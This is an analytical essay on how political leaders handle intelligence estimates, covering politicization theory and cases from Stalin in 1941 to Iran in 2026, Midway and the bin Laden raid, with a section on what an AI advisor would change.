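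Leaders and analysts can also agree too easily, which Rovner calls *excessive harmony*. Analysts stop challenging leaders' beliefs and leaders stop questioning analysts' conclusions, as happened in Israel before the surprise attack of 1973. This is rare among human advisors, but something similar could happen with an AI advisor that is usually right.

Rovner found politicization the most puzzling of these because a president has no duty to follow an estimate and could ignore it rather than risk a scandal by changing it. He argues that presidents want to use estimates to persuade other people. Intelligence agencies have secret sources, so their support persuades the public in a way that a minister's speech cannot, and secrecy lets the president avoid giving details. But honest estimates are less persuasive because they are full of qualifications and dissents, so a president has a reason to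 press the agencies to remove these.

Rovner calls this the oversell model, and it has two conditions. The leader must have publicly committed to a policy, so that backing down would be embarrassing. She must also face opposition from what he calls a critical constituency, a domestic group able to damage the policy or her political future. A leader who hasn't committed can live with an ambiguous estimate, and one who faces no such opposition can ignore the agencies because she doesn't need their support. Rovner expects direct politicization when the commitment and the opposition are both strong, and indirect politicization when they are weaker.

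Rovner tested this against three other explanations, which hold that leaders politicize intelligence when its chiefs are personally close to them, when the agencies sit too near policymakers in the structure of government, or when the agencies depend on leaders for money and protection. He compared six cases in pairs, and in the most telling pair both cases involve President Johnson. In 1964, when Johnson had made no firm commitment on Vietnam and faced little opposition, he ignored unwelcome estimates about the war. In 1967, when he had committed himself and the opposition was large, his White House forced the CIA to accept the military's lower count of enemy forces. Johnson's personality can't explain the difference. The change of CIA director, from one he kept at a distance to one he respected, might explain it, but Rovner judged that domestic politics better explained the timing and form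 of the pressure.

Five of Rovner's six cases involve politicization, because he set out to cover almost all the major American examples of the previous four decades. The cases can show that leaders who press analysts usually have both a public commitment and dangerous opponents, but they are much weaker evidence of how often leaders in that position leave analysts alone. To estimate that, someone would have to collect cases of controversial policies where nothing improper happened, and historians have little reason to write about those.

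Rovner and Jervis also differ over the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons in 2002. Rovner blames political pressure for much of their certainty. Jervis agrees that pressure discouraged doubt, but he doesn't think it caused the central error, because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war made the same one. He adds that when leaders misquote or cherry-pick intelligence, it shows that the analysts haven't given in to pressure, because if they had, leaders could make their case by quoting them accurately.

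Pressure on analysts can be hard to recognise, even for the people involved. Mohr (2023), in *Toward a More Constructive Conversation between Policymakers and Intelligence Analysts*, recalls a fairly plain case, in which an officer told him that they needed to "sing from the same sheet of music". But a leader who keeps asking analysts to look at the evidence again may be doing her job. Jervis suggests checking whether leaders sent back only the estimates they disliked, though he admits that this would not settle the matter, because a leader has good reason to look hardest at conclusions she finds implausible.

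### Should analysts keep their distance?

If leaders sometimes pressure analysts, one obvious remedy is to keep the two apart. People associate this view with Sherman Kent, who directed the American Office of National Estimates from 1953 to 1967. Analysts who help make a policy start to want it to succeed and may stop noticing signs that it is failing. Rovner cites a former chair of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, who warned that the excitement of joining the "magic circle" around a leader in a crisis makes objectivity impossible.

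Robert Gates, who led the CIA in the early 1990s, took the opposite view. He told its staff in 1992 that if they ignored policymakers' interests, their work would become irrelevant. The CIA's *Facts Findings Forecasts Fortunes* compares analysts to scouts who work for a football coach, and says they should treat the most important policymakers as clients. Ford, who spent decades working on American intelligence estimates, thought a good officer has the most influence in conversation, because the leader can ask him questions, whereas she doesn't know the people who write the estimates.

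The disagreement is smaller than the names suggest. Kent wrote that analysts could be too close to leaders or too far from them, and that "the greater danger is the one of being too far". Both men wanted analysis that was honest and useful. An analyst who spends time with a leader learns what she needs to know, which makes his work more relevant, but he also learns what she wants to hear, which Prendergast's yes-men need to know in order to slant their reports.

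Rovner's findings suggest that distance protects analysts less than Kent's followers hoped. Richard Nixon distrusted the CIA and kept it well away from his decisions, but his administration still pressed it to change an estimate of Soviet missiles. Marrin agrees with Gates, at least on influence. *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023) describes Marrin's proposal for a much closer relationship, in which the analyst's intelligence becomes the policymaker's own knowledge. That would replace deference with persuasion, which takes a great deal of a leader's time.

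### Which causes would an AI advisor remove?

Some of these conflicts arise because the advisors are people with jobs to protect. Others come from the leader's own position.

| Cause of conflict | Where it lies | What happens with an AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts fear for their careers | Advisor | Goes, but its maker may fear losing a customer |
| Agencies compete for money and influence | Advisor | Mostly goes |
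| Unwelcome estimates leak | Advisor | Shrinks if few people see the answers |
| Estimates arrive late or are too long to read | Advisor | Mostly goes |
| The leader suspects the advisor's politics | Both | Moves to the AI and its maker |
| She needs public support | Leader | Stays |
| Reversing a policy would cost her personally | Leader | Stays |
| She trusts her own beliefs and impressions | Leader | Stays |
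| She must choose between values | Leader | Stays |

Some of the causes lie with the advisors. Rovner cites historians who found that US Air Force intelligence gave higher estimates of the Soviet threat than other agencies because the Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers and promoted analysts who helped justify them. An AI advisor would have no promotion to gain from inflating its estimates. It could also ease the problem of distance, because a leader can ask it a question without revealing her opinion, while a human analyst who works with her every day will know her opinion anyway.

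A leader who expects a gloomy estimate to leak to the newspapers may prefer not to ask for one. She could privately ask an AI what would happen if her policy failed without anyone taking the question as a sign that she was losing faith in it, though this depends on who can read the record of the conversation.

Leaders would probably still suspect their advisor's politics if the advisor were an AI. Jervis observed that Republican presidents have clashed with the CIA more than Democratic ones have, partly because they regard its analysts as liberals, and he thought they had some reason to. A leader can likewise suspect political bias in an AI company's staff or in the text used to train its model.

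If Jervis and Rovner are right, the causes on the leader's side matter more. Johnson treated the same agency differently once his political position changed. Jervis thought that the desire to continue a policy, the need for political support and the pain of facing failure explained more than the personalities or organisations involved. He gives an example from outside intelligence. The US Forest Service had been founded to prevent fires, so it abolished its research unit when the researchers found that controlled fires were good for forests.

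AI advisors might even make it easier for leaders to win public support. A president presses an intelligence agency because its endorsement impresses voters, and if voters came to trust AI forecasts, she would want an AI's endorsement too. She could get it without threatening anyone, by rewording her question until the answer suited her. Her opponents could question the same system, which they can't do with a secret estimate, but they wouldn't have the classified material she had given it.

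## Which estimates did leaders discard, and why?

Leaders may reject an estimate because it threatens their policy, as Jervis and Rovner expect, or because its sources are poor and the last few alarms were false. The precautions a leader took can help tell these reasons apart. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the analysts are right, and her country would lose 100 units if caught unprepared. A precaution that prevents this loss is still worth taking if it uses up fewer than 10 units. So a leader who honestly doubts a warning should still take precautions that use few resources, unless they carry dangers of their own.

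### Stalin and the German invasion, 1941

On 17 June 1941, five days before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Stalin received a report from an agent in German air force headquarters that Germany had finished its preparations and could strike at any time. Pavel Fitin, who ran Soviet foreign intelligence, later wrote in a memoir included in Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015) that his Berlin station had named 22 June as the date. The published text of the report gives no date for the attack, so he may have added it in hindsight.

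Other reports conflicted. In February an agent had given 20 May as the start of the attack. In March Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, described the likely routes of a German attack between 15 May and 15 June, but concluded that the documents and rumours about a war that spring were disinformation.

Stalin signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler in 1939. He thought Hitler would not attack the Soviet Union before defeating Britain, and he suspected the British of spreading warnings to draw him into the war. In April 1941 he received a summary of a conversation in which Hitler spoke of invading in late June. That month he increased Soviet deliveries of grain, oil and metal to Germany, according to Global Village Space.

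Stalin wrote on the report from the agent in the air force headquarters that the man was a "disinformer", and added some obscenities, the historian Kirill Anderson recounts in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*. He kept his troops from going on full alert until a few hours before the attack. On the first day the Germans destroyed about 1,200 Soviet aircraft, most of them on the ground, and by the end of the year they had taken around three million prisoners.

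Stalin had reasons to doubt the warnings. Several predicted dates had passed without an attack, the Germans were running a deception campaign, and Britain did want him in the war. Anderson finds it hard to say whether Stalin believed the attack would come later or only hoped so. But Stalin was partly responsible for the confusion in his intelligence. He had ordered several of Golikov's predecessors shot, which gave Golikov a strong reason to call unwelcome reports disinformation.

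Doubt also can't explain the lack of precautions. Full mobilisation might have provoked Hitler, as Stalin feared, but the Soviets could have spread out and hidden their aircraft without provoking anyone. Many aircraft still stood in the open on 22 June.

### Johnson and Vietnam, 1964–68

The CIA warned Lyndon Johnson about his own policy in Vietnam. In November 1964 an intelligence panel with CIA members doubted that bombing North Vietnam would break its will to fight. In April 1965 John McCone, the CIA's director, warned that American ground troops would get bogged down in a jungle war they could not win. But he advised Johnson to bomb the North much harder, not to leave. In September 1967 his successor, Richard Helms, sent Johnson a secret memorandum in which a senior analyst argued that the United States could accept defeat in Vietnam without lasting damage to its position in the world.

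Johnson already expected the war to go badly. In May 1964 he told his national security adviser by phone that he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for but didn't see how to get out. He remembered how Republicans had blamed Harry Truman for "losing" China to communism, and he expected worse if he lost Vietnam. By 1967 he had sent nearly half a million troops there.

Johnson seems to have kept the 1967 memorandum to himself. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, wrote decades later that Johnson had never shown it to him. An estimate of enemy numbers was harder to keep quiet because the totals reached Congress and the press. The military counted about 250,000 enemy fighters, while the CIA thought the total was closer to 500,000, according to The Bulwark's *I’ve Seen People Misuse Intelligence Before. It Never Ends Well*, an essay by a former American commander in Iraq. Much of the gap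 came from part-time village militia, whom the American command in Saigon wanted to leave out. In one cable, the command objected that the higher total would contradict the image of success it had been presenting. The CIA gave in and accepted a figure of no more than 248,000. The Bulwark essay blames the military for this, whereas Rovner attributes more of the pressure to the White House.

A few months later, at the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked cities and bases across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. They suffered heavy losses, and the Viet Cong, the southern guerrilla force, never recovered. But Americans had been hearing that victory was near. In March Johnson announced that he would not run for re-election.

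Johnson could have pointed to an earlier CIA mistake. In 1963 McCone rejected a gloomy draft estimate on Vietnam, and the final version was far too optimistic. Johnson's commanders, who had many more people in the field than the CIA, also disagreed with its analysts. Even the argument about the militia had some merit, since many of its members were old men or boys without guns. But the command had included militia in its own totals until captured documents suggested there were far more of them than it had thought. An honest disagreement about who counts as a soldier could have ended with two separate totals in the estimate.

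The telephone call matters most because it shows that Johnson largely shared the CIA's pessimism, so doubts about the agency's judgment can't explain why he set that pessimism aside. More accurate analysis would probably not have changed his policy, because he already believed much of what the CIA had concluded and feared the political consequences of acting on it.

### Israel in October 1973, and again in 2023

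Israel's military intelligence, under General Eli Zeira, got the estimate itself wrong before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. It had seen both armies massing on the borders and the Soviet Union flying its advisers' families home. On 5 October its analysts listed the signs of an attack at length but still concluded that Egypt was unlikely to start a war.

Zeira held to what Israelis later called "the concept", the belief that Egypt would not fight until it had bombers and missiles able to reach deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The belief rested on evidence from an excellent Egyptian source, and it had been true. But in late 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided not to wait for those weapons, and Zeira kept relying on the concept. Prime Minister Golda Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, relied on Zeira. They were also committed to letting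 the other side fire first, because they feared losing American support if Israel appeared to start the war.

Israel's leaders had good reasons to trust Zeira, their head of military intelligence. Sadat had called 1971 a year of decision and then done nothing. In May 1973 the army's chief of staff ordered an expensive partial mobilisation, although Zeira judged war unlikely, and no war came. That made Zeira look wise, but it was weak evidence of skill, because an advisor who always predicted "no war" would also have been right.

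Some warnings did reach Meir without passing through Zeira's analysts. King Hussein of Jordan told her in person on 25 September that Syria was in position to attack, and she asked her experts, who reassured her. She did not order a large mobilisation until the Egyptian source himself warned, in the early hours of 6 October, that war was about to begin. The attack began that afternoon. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war, an official inquiry recommended Zeira's removal, and Meir resigned in 1974.

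Meir set aside raw evidence and relied on an expert's interpretation of it, as people usually recommend that leaders do. She could have held more reserves ready at moderate cost, but her advisor was so confident that even this seemed unnecessary. Her mistake was closer to following advice she could not check than to ignoring correct advice.

Israel responded by giving military intelligence a unit whose job was to argue against the prevailing view. Fifty years later its intelligence services again trusted a general belief, this time that Hamas did not want a war, over specific evidence. They had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault from Gaza more than a year before Hamas carried it out on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people. Officers judged the plan beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a superior dismissed her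 concern. Unlike in 1973, it isn't clear that the prime minister ever saw the most important document, so the estimate may have failed before any leader could neglect it.

### Iraq, 2002–03

American intelligence agencies gave George W. Bush's administration two sets of judgments about Iraq within four months. In October 2002 they stated with high confidence that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought he was rebuilding his nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts dissented. In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council completed two assessments of what might follow an invasion. It expected building a democracy to be long, difficult and probably turbulent, and it saw a significant chance that Iraqi groups would fight one another unless an occupying force prevented them.

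By then Bush had largely committed to removing Saddam. He and his advisors believed the weapons existed, and several of them expected Iraqis to welcome the invasion and a new government to take over quickly.

The administration publicised a version of the weapons estimate that left out most of the doubts and dissents. George Tenet, the CIA's director, assured the White House that the case was a "slam dunk". Even so, a White House official admitted in 2003 that Bush had not read the whole estimate. The assessments of the aftermath had almost no visible effect. Paul Pillar, who coordinated them, later wrote that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war.

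Inspectors found no stockpiles of weapons. An insurgency grew against the occupation, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, played it down as "pockets of resistance", according to The Bulwark. Nearly 4,500 American troops and far more Iraqis died over the next eight years.

Bush had reasons to believe the weapons estimate. Saddam had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, and after the 1991 war inspectors had found a larger nuclear programme than the agencies had expected. That history became a weaker excuse over the winter, as inspectors returned to Iraq and found no stockpiles, but the administration did not order a new estimate.

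Leaders could also reasonably dispute the forecasts of the aftermath, which rested more on history and general judgment than on secret sources. Jervis thought that analysts have no special authority on such questions. One precaution that followed from the forecasts, preparing for several hundred thousand occupation troops as the US army's chief of staff suggested, would have been expensive. But keeping the Iraqi army together and paying its soldiers would have cost much less, and the occupation authority disbanded it in May 2003.

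Leaders promoted the estimate that supported the war and ignored the other, more accurate one. Both came from the same agencies, so general distrust of the agencies can't explain the difference. The contrast between the two is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than either would be alone.

### The United States and Iran, 2025–26

Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She said its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. In June Donald Trump said Iran was "very close" to having a weapon. When reporters reminded him of her testimony, he replied, "I don't care what she said," according to *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025). Days later he ordered the bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites. PBS News reported that Gabbard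 insisted she and the president were "on the same page".

Trump's position had some basis. Iran was close to having bomb-grade uranium, though experts thought it would need anywhere from months to two years to produce a usable weapon (Sherman, 2025). Gabbard was describing what Iran had decided, and a president could accept her judgment and still think a hostile government was too close to a bomb. Trump did not make that argument when reporters asked him about her testimony.

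Trump then said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The Defense Intelligence Agency had first estimated, with limited confidence, that they set it back by only a few months. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* describes how Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cited CIA, Israeli and international reports of severe damage that would take years to repair. General Dan Caine, the country's top military officer, left the question to the intelligence agencies. Because the assessments conflicted, Trump had fair grounds to doubt an early one, but not to be certain that the programme had been destroyed.

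#### The officials who lost their jobs

In August 2025 Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of U.S. strikes on Iran* (Toropin, Jalonick and Price, 2025) noted that the agency's estimate of the strikes had angered Trump and had leaked. A defence official confirmed the dismissal to the Washington Examiner but did not explain it. *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that contradicting Trump probably mattered more than the leak.

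Three months earlier Gabbard had dismissed Mike Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. The administration had justified deporting Venezuelan immigrants by claiming that Venezuela's government worked with a gang, Tren de Aragua. In an April memo the council reported that it had found no such coordination, a view the agencies broadly supported, according to The Week's *Gabbard fires intelligence chiefs after Venezuela report*. Gabbard dismissed the two a week after the memo became public. Klepper (2025) reported in *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* that her office said they opposed Trump and that she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, but gave no examples. She also moved the staff who prepare the president's daily brief from the CIA into her own organisation.

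New administrations often replace senior officials, so the timing doesn't prove why these three lost their jobs. Whatever the reason, analysts may conclude that their jobs depend on agreeing with the president. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that was the only conclusion they could draw without evidence to justify the firings.

#### The advice before the 2026 war

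Analysts still delivered bad news after the dismissals. In February 2026 the National Intelligence Council judged that neither limited airstrikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power in Iran, even if the attackers killed the country's leaders. *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) cites two unnamed people who knew the classified report. The CIA thought that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guard might replace Khamenei. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, proposed a plan with four objectives. American officials judged the first two achievable with American intelligence and military power, but considered the other two, including regime change, detached from reality. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, reportedly called the regime-change scenario "farcical".

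Players in years of American war games had also concluded that Iran would answer a major attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026) quotes Dennis Ross, an Obama White House official, as saying that players focused on the strait "without exception".

Trump had several reasons for optimism. In June 2025 he had rejected an Israeli plan to kill Khamenei (Fortune, 2026), but the bombing that month and the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026 had gone well for him. Netanyahu and senior aides told him Iran was at its weakest in decades. Some of his officials thought Iran could not close the strait without stopping its own oil exports.

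According to Ynetnews's summary of an August Wall Street Journal investigation, Trump called Gabbard to the Oval Office days before the war and asked whether a full attack was the right move. She warned that killing Khamenei could bring a harsher government to power and that Iran would probably close the strait and strike American forces. Vice President JD Vance argued for trying negotiations first. When Trump suggested that the military could deal with complications as they arose, Hegseth and Caine told him they would manage, and he attacked on 28 February.

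Israel killed Khamenei, and Iran's clerics replaced him with his son, Mojtaba, whom observers consider even more hardline. Iran closed the strait within days. Trump turned to a naval blockade in April. In May the CIA estimated that Iran could withstand it for at least three to four months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026). By late August about 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members had died in combat-related operations, according to Ynetnews. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported in early December that Iran was still setting conditions for reopening the strait and that tankers were still coming under attack. It also reported that Trump said the blockade was working well enough that he didn't need a deal.

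#### Did Trump have good grounds for doubt?

Iran's earlier threats to close the strait were weak evidence of what it would do in 2026. It had made such threats many times, but it backed down after a secret American warning in the winter of 2011–12 and did not close the strait after the bombing of June 2025. Someone who looked only at that record would have expected another bluff, but neither crisis involved a major attack like the one in the war games. In 2026 Trump was calling for the fall of the government, so Iran's leaders had much less to lose by closing the strait.

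The analysts and planners also got some things wrong. The Pentagon expected Iran to rely on mines, which would have stopped Iranian tankers too, but Iran mainly used missiles and cheap drones, and its own oil kept moving for weeks. The White House says it prepared for a closure, and American forces did destroy more than 40 mine-laying vessels. RUSI argues that an administration expecting serious retaliation would also have sent more air defences to the Gulf states in advance and concentrated on Iran's small attack boats. By this test, Trump took the threat from mines seriously but not the broader warning.

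Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* considers the more generous reading that Trump made a defensible decision based on disputed assessments and was unlucky. It rejects this reading because most senior officials had flatly dismissed regime change through force. But their dismissal doesn't fully settle whether the decision was defensible. The same officials thought parts of the plan would work, Caine described the risks without recommending for or against war, and a president might want to damage Iran's military even if its government survived. The evidence is strong that Trump was warned about regime change and the strait, but weaker that his advisors told him not to fight.

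Hindsight may also have shaped the accounts. Officials who talk to reporters six months into an unpopular war have an incentive to remember warning against it. After a Senate hearing in March, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council wrote for USC Dornsife that Gabbard had clearly played no part in the decision, which is hard to reconcile with the August account of her Oval Office meeting. At that hearing, Gabbard refused to say whether she had warned Trump about the strait (Tucker, Klepper and Groves, 2026). The report of the council's February assessment deserves more trust because it appeared only nine days into the war. Ratcliffe's testimony is stronger evidence still because he said on the record that the White House had received analysis about the strait (The Washington Times, 2026).

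Gabbard's testimony also showed how analysis can reach a leader intact and still be weakened in public. According to Time (2026), she wrote in her prepared statement that Iran had not rebuilt its ability to enrich uranium, but left this out when she read it aloud. Trump had been claiming that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. She resigned in May, citing her husband's cancer, so her departure does not belong with the dismissals of 2025.

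### The warnings nobody studies

All these cases ended badly, and researchers seldom study the warnings that leaders rightly ignored. Suppose analysts warn of an attack on 100 occasions, each time correctly putting the chance at 10%, and the leader ignores every warning. Ten attacks follow. A historian who studies only those ten will find an ignored warning before each one and may conclude that the leader was foolish. But if mobilising does 1 unit of harm each time and each surprise does 5 units of extra harm, ignoring all the warnings does 50 units of harm and heeding them all does 100, so the leader was right. If each surprise does 30 units of extra harm, ignoring the warnings does 300 and the leader was badly wrong. The historian can't tell which policy was better without knowing about the other 90 warnings and how much harm mobilising would have done.

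Familiar examples fill the possible combinations unevenly.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leader followed it | Midway, 1942 | Israel, 1973; Iraq's weapons, 2002 |
| Leader set it aside | Germany's attack, 1941; Iraq's aftermath, 2003; regime change in Iran, 2026 | Kyiv, 2022 |

In 2022 most American intelligence agencies expected Russia to take Kyiv within about three days, according to The Bulwark. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, stayed in the city and Ukraine held it, so nobody accuses him of ignoring better analysis. There must be many less dramatic cases, because estimates are often wrong. American analysts told Jimmy Carter in 1978 that Iran was not even in a "pre-revolutionary" situation, and within months the Shah had fallen. Ford describes how American analysts also failed to give clear warning of the North Korean invasion of 1950 and the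 Chinese attack that followed.

Because of the selection problem, historians can't use these disasters to estimate how often leaders are wrong to ignore advice. The problem is less serious for comparisons within a single case, such as how the Bush administration treated its two sets of Iraq estimates, because the agencies and leaders stay the same. To measure the overall rate, historians would have to sample old estimates without knowing what happened next, and only then look up what the leaders did and how events turned out. An AI advisor could make such a sample easier to collect if someone keeps every forecast and records what the leader did with it.

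## Which estimates did leaders act on, and why?

Leaders also act on good estimates, although advice that succeeds tends to look obvious afterwards. A leader who acts on advice hasn't necessarily deferred to it, since the advisor may only have informed or persuaded her.

### Eisenhower and the D-Day forecast, 1944

The Allied invasion of Normandy needed moderate winds and little cloud as well as the right moon and tide. In June 1944, the moon and tide were right on the 5th, 6th, 19th and 20th. Lawrence Hogben, a naval forecaster, recalls that he and his colleagues put the odds at 13 to 1 against suitable weather on any one of those days.

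The planners asked how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather. The British Met Office offered a day or two, the American air force offered five days, and the Royal Navy promised nothing. Two forecasters from each service debated the forecast by telephone, and James Stagg, the chief meteorological officer at General Dwight Eisenhower's headquarters, brought the result to Eisenhower, the supreme commander. They practised throughout May. Hogben remembers the five-day forecasts as "terrible", but Stagg was able to give Eisenhower 18 two-day forecasts that proved substantially correct, so by June Eisenhower knew he could use the two-day forecasts.

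On the evening of Saturday 3 June, the American team still expected good weather for Monday the 5th, but the other two teams didn't. Overnight, new observations showed a storm front heading for the Channel, and the Americans conceded. At 4 a.m. on Sunday, two hours before the main force was due to sail, Eisenhower postponed the invasion by a day. The weather that morning was quiet, with only a light breeze, according to the Royal Meteorological Society's *How a weather forecast made history*. The storm arrived on Monday, roughly when predicted. By then the forecasters had predicted a lull for Tuesday, though the Met Office was hesitant, and Eisenhower had ordered the invasion to go ahead.

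Few commanders have deferred to analysts more fully than Eisenhower did when he postponed D-Day. He delayed the invasion in calm weather because forecasters with a good record told him a storm was coming. His deputy, Arthur Tedder, asked how confident they were, as the American Meteorological Society notes, but the commanders had no independent way to check the answer.

The record was weaker than it looked, because May had been mostly pleasant. If 25 of a month's 31 days are fine, someone who predicts fine weather every day will be right 81% of the time without any skill. Hogben himself says that forecasting became much harder in June, when the weather began to change. On 17 June the three teams all predicted calm for the 19th, and a gale that day destroyed one of the two artificial harbours off the beaches.

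Even the forecast for 6 June was partly wrong. The meteorologist Anders Persson found that the fair weather the Allies expected between two storms never arrived. The first storm lingered, and although the clouds lifted, the wind hardly dropped and the rough sea made many soldiers sick. The American Meteorological Society's summary of his research attributes the forecast's success more to luck than to skill. Hogben credits the committee, arguing that the Americans alone might have sent the fleet into the storm on Monday, 5 June, and that the Met Office alone might have missed the chance to land on Tuesday, leaving the 19th as the next opportunity. Fleming, in *Sverre Petterssen, the Bergen School, and the Forecasts for D-Day*, agrees that following the American forecast would have meant disaster on 5 June. The decision to postpone looks sounder than the decision to go, because all three teams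 had agreed about the storm by Sunday morning and it came.

The Germans also acted on a meteorologist's advice. On 4 June Field Marshal Erwin Rommel's chief forecaster said there would be no invasion for two weeks, because the Allies had let three fine spells pass in May and nobody could count on another. Rommel went home on leave. Persson judged the German weather forecast for 6 June more realistic than the Allied one. The Germans' mistake was to treat a forecaster as an authority on what Eisenhower would do in poor weather.

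### Nimitz and his codebreakers, 1942

Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American analysts had many hints but no forecast that named the place and the day. They could read Japan's diplomatic code, but much of its naval traffic was still unreadable. Shortly before the attack, the navy's codebreakers in Hawaii told Admiral Husband Kimmel, the Pacific Fleet's commander, that they didn't know exactly where four Japanese aircraft carriers were. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* argues that the greater failure was one of imagination, because American officials didn't think anyone could surprise such a heavily defended base.

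Kimmel's successor, Chester Nimitz, relied on many of the same people. Joseph Rochefort still led the codebreakers, and Edwin Layton was still the fleet's intelligence officer. By the spring of 1942 the codebreakers could read part of the main Japanese naval code. Nimitz reported in late May that the navy was picking up about 60% of the possible messages and decoding about 40% of those, or about 24% of the total.

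They had also begun to build a better record. In April they warned that Japan was preparing to attack Port Moresby in New Guinea. General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence staff in Australia doubted it, but the Japanese force came, and the American navy met it in the Battle of the Coral Sea in early May. The Cipher Brief's *The Battle of Midway Still Teaches the Value of Intelligence* attributes Nimitz's trust in his team to accurate predictions like this one.

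#### A forecast that could fail

Nimitz asked Layton to imagine himself as the Japanese commander and told him to be specific. Layton knew he would have to risk being wrong, he recalled in a memoir quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway* (2009). On 27 May he said that Japanese carriers would probably attack Midway on the morning of 4 June, approaching from the north-west on a bearing of 325 degrees. American aircraft would be able to sight them about 175 miles from Midway at around seven o'clock. Nimitz later told him that his forecast had been off by only five miles, five degrees and five minutes. American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers in the battle.

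The Japanese messages called the target "AF". Analysts in the Pacific had identified AF as Midway in March, but in mid-May some colleagues in Washington still thought it might be Samoa, Hawaii or the American west coast. In the usual story, Rochefort's team had the garrison on Midway report by uncoded radio that it was short of fresh water. On 22 May analysts in Melbourne published a decoded Japanese message saying that AF had only enough water for two weeks.

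The test convinced people who couldn't judge the codebreaking. If AF had been Samoa, the Japanese would have had no reason to report Midway's water problem as AF's. A sceptic could therefore be persuaded by the result instead of deferring to Rochefort's reputation.

However, Nimitz seems not to have needed it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *A Priceless Advantage*, a history of the codebreaking, shows that on 12 May he thought the target might be Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is. By the 16th he expected an attack on Midway and had ordered one carrier force back to Hawaii, and on the 18th he told both his carrier forces to hurry. The decoded message about the water came four days later. The same history says there is no direct evidence that the ruse happened as people tell it, though the Japanese message survives. It also uses the messages of Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy,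 to show that he largely agreed with Nimitz by 17 May, while staff below him still had doubts. This only partly fits Layton's memory that Nimitz had backed his analysts against King.

Wirtz (2025), in *The Battle of Midway*, points out that Nimitz and his staff made an effort to learn how the analysts reached their estimates. Nimitz also assigned a captain, James Steele, to review the evidence and argue against those estimates. Nimitz still had to trust his team because he couldn't decode messages himself, but he had checked much more of their reasoning than Eisenhower could check of a weather forecast.

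#### Commanders who doubted the same codebreakers

Other commanders received similar intelligence and didn't believe it. General Delos Emmons, who led the army in Hawaii, thought Nimitz should plan for what the Japanese could do rather than what they seemed to intend. He kept this view even when Nimitz began sending him the reports. After the battle, he apologised with a large bottle of champagne. Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded the naval force in Alaska, received a forecast of the Japanese attack there, including its likely timing. He suspected a trick and put his main force 400 miles south of his base on Kodiak Island.

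Their suspicion was reasonable up to a point, because someone trying to deceive them would also want to supply precise information. George Marshall, the head of the army, later told Congress how much it had worried him that one Japanese unit gave Midway as its postal address, which had seemed "a little bit too thick". Nimitz limited this risk by sending his carriers where they could also defend Pearl Harbor if the forecast was wrong.

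The codebreakers' record was the same whoever read their reports, so it can't explain why Nimitz believed them and Theobald didn't. Wirtz thinks the difference was trust, which Nimitz's staff and the analysts had built by working together continually, whereas Theobald had only just reached Alaska. Emmons's job suggests another explanation. He had to defend Oahu, and believing the forecast meant letting ships and aircraft go elsewhere.

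### Obama and the bin Laden raid, 2011

In the spring of 2011, CIA analysts told Barack Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had no photograph of him and no source who had seen him there. The evidence also fitted either another terrorist, a drug dealer, or a rich recluse.

Obama asked his advisors how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in the compound in Abbottabad. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects their answers from journalists' accounts. The leader of the CIA team said 95%, Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%, most others said about 80%, and a few said 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and said the odds were about fifty-fifty. A week after the raid, he called it "a 55/45 situation" on television,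 The Washington Times reported.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the range should not have confused him. If two advisors say 40% and 80%, and he has no reason to trust one more than the other, he should act as if the chance is 60%. They compare this to drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which is which. If 40% of the marbles in one urn are red and 80% in the other, the chance of drawing a red one is 60%, and knowing that there are two urns shouldn't change how someone bets.

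That method would have given Obama a higher estimate than the one he settled on. An equal average of 95, 80, 60 and 40 is about 69%, and following the majority would have put him near 80%. His figure was lower than most of his advisors' estimates, so he was using his own judgment. He needed their information to decide, but he didn't adopt their confidence in it. Nobody can calculate how much weight he gave their advice, because he left no estimate from before he heard it.

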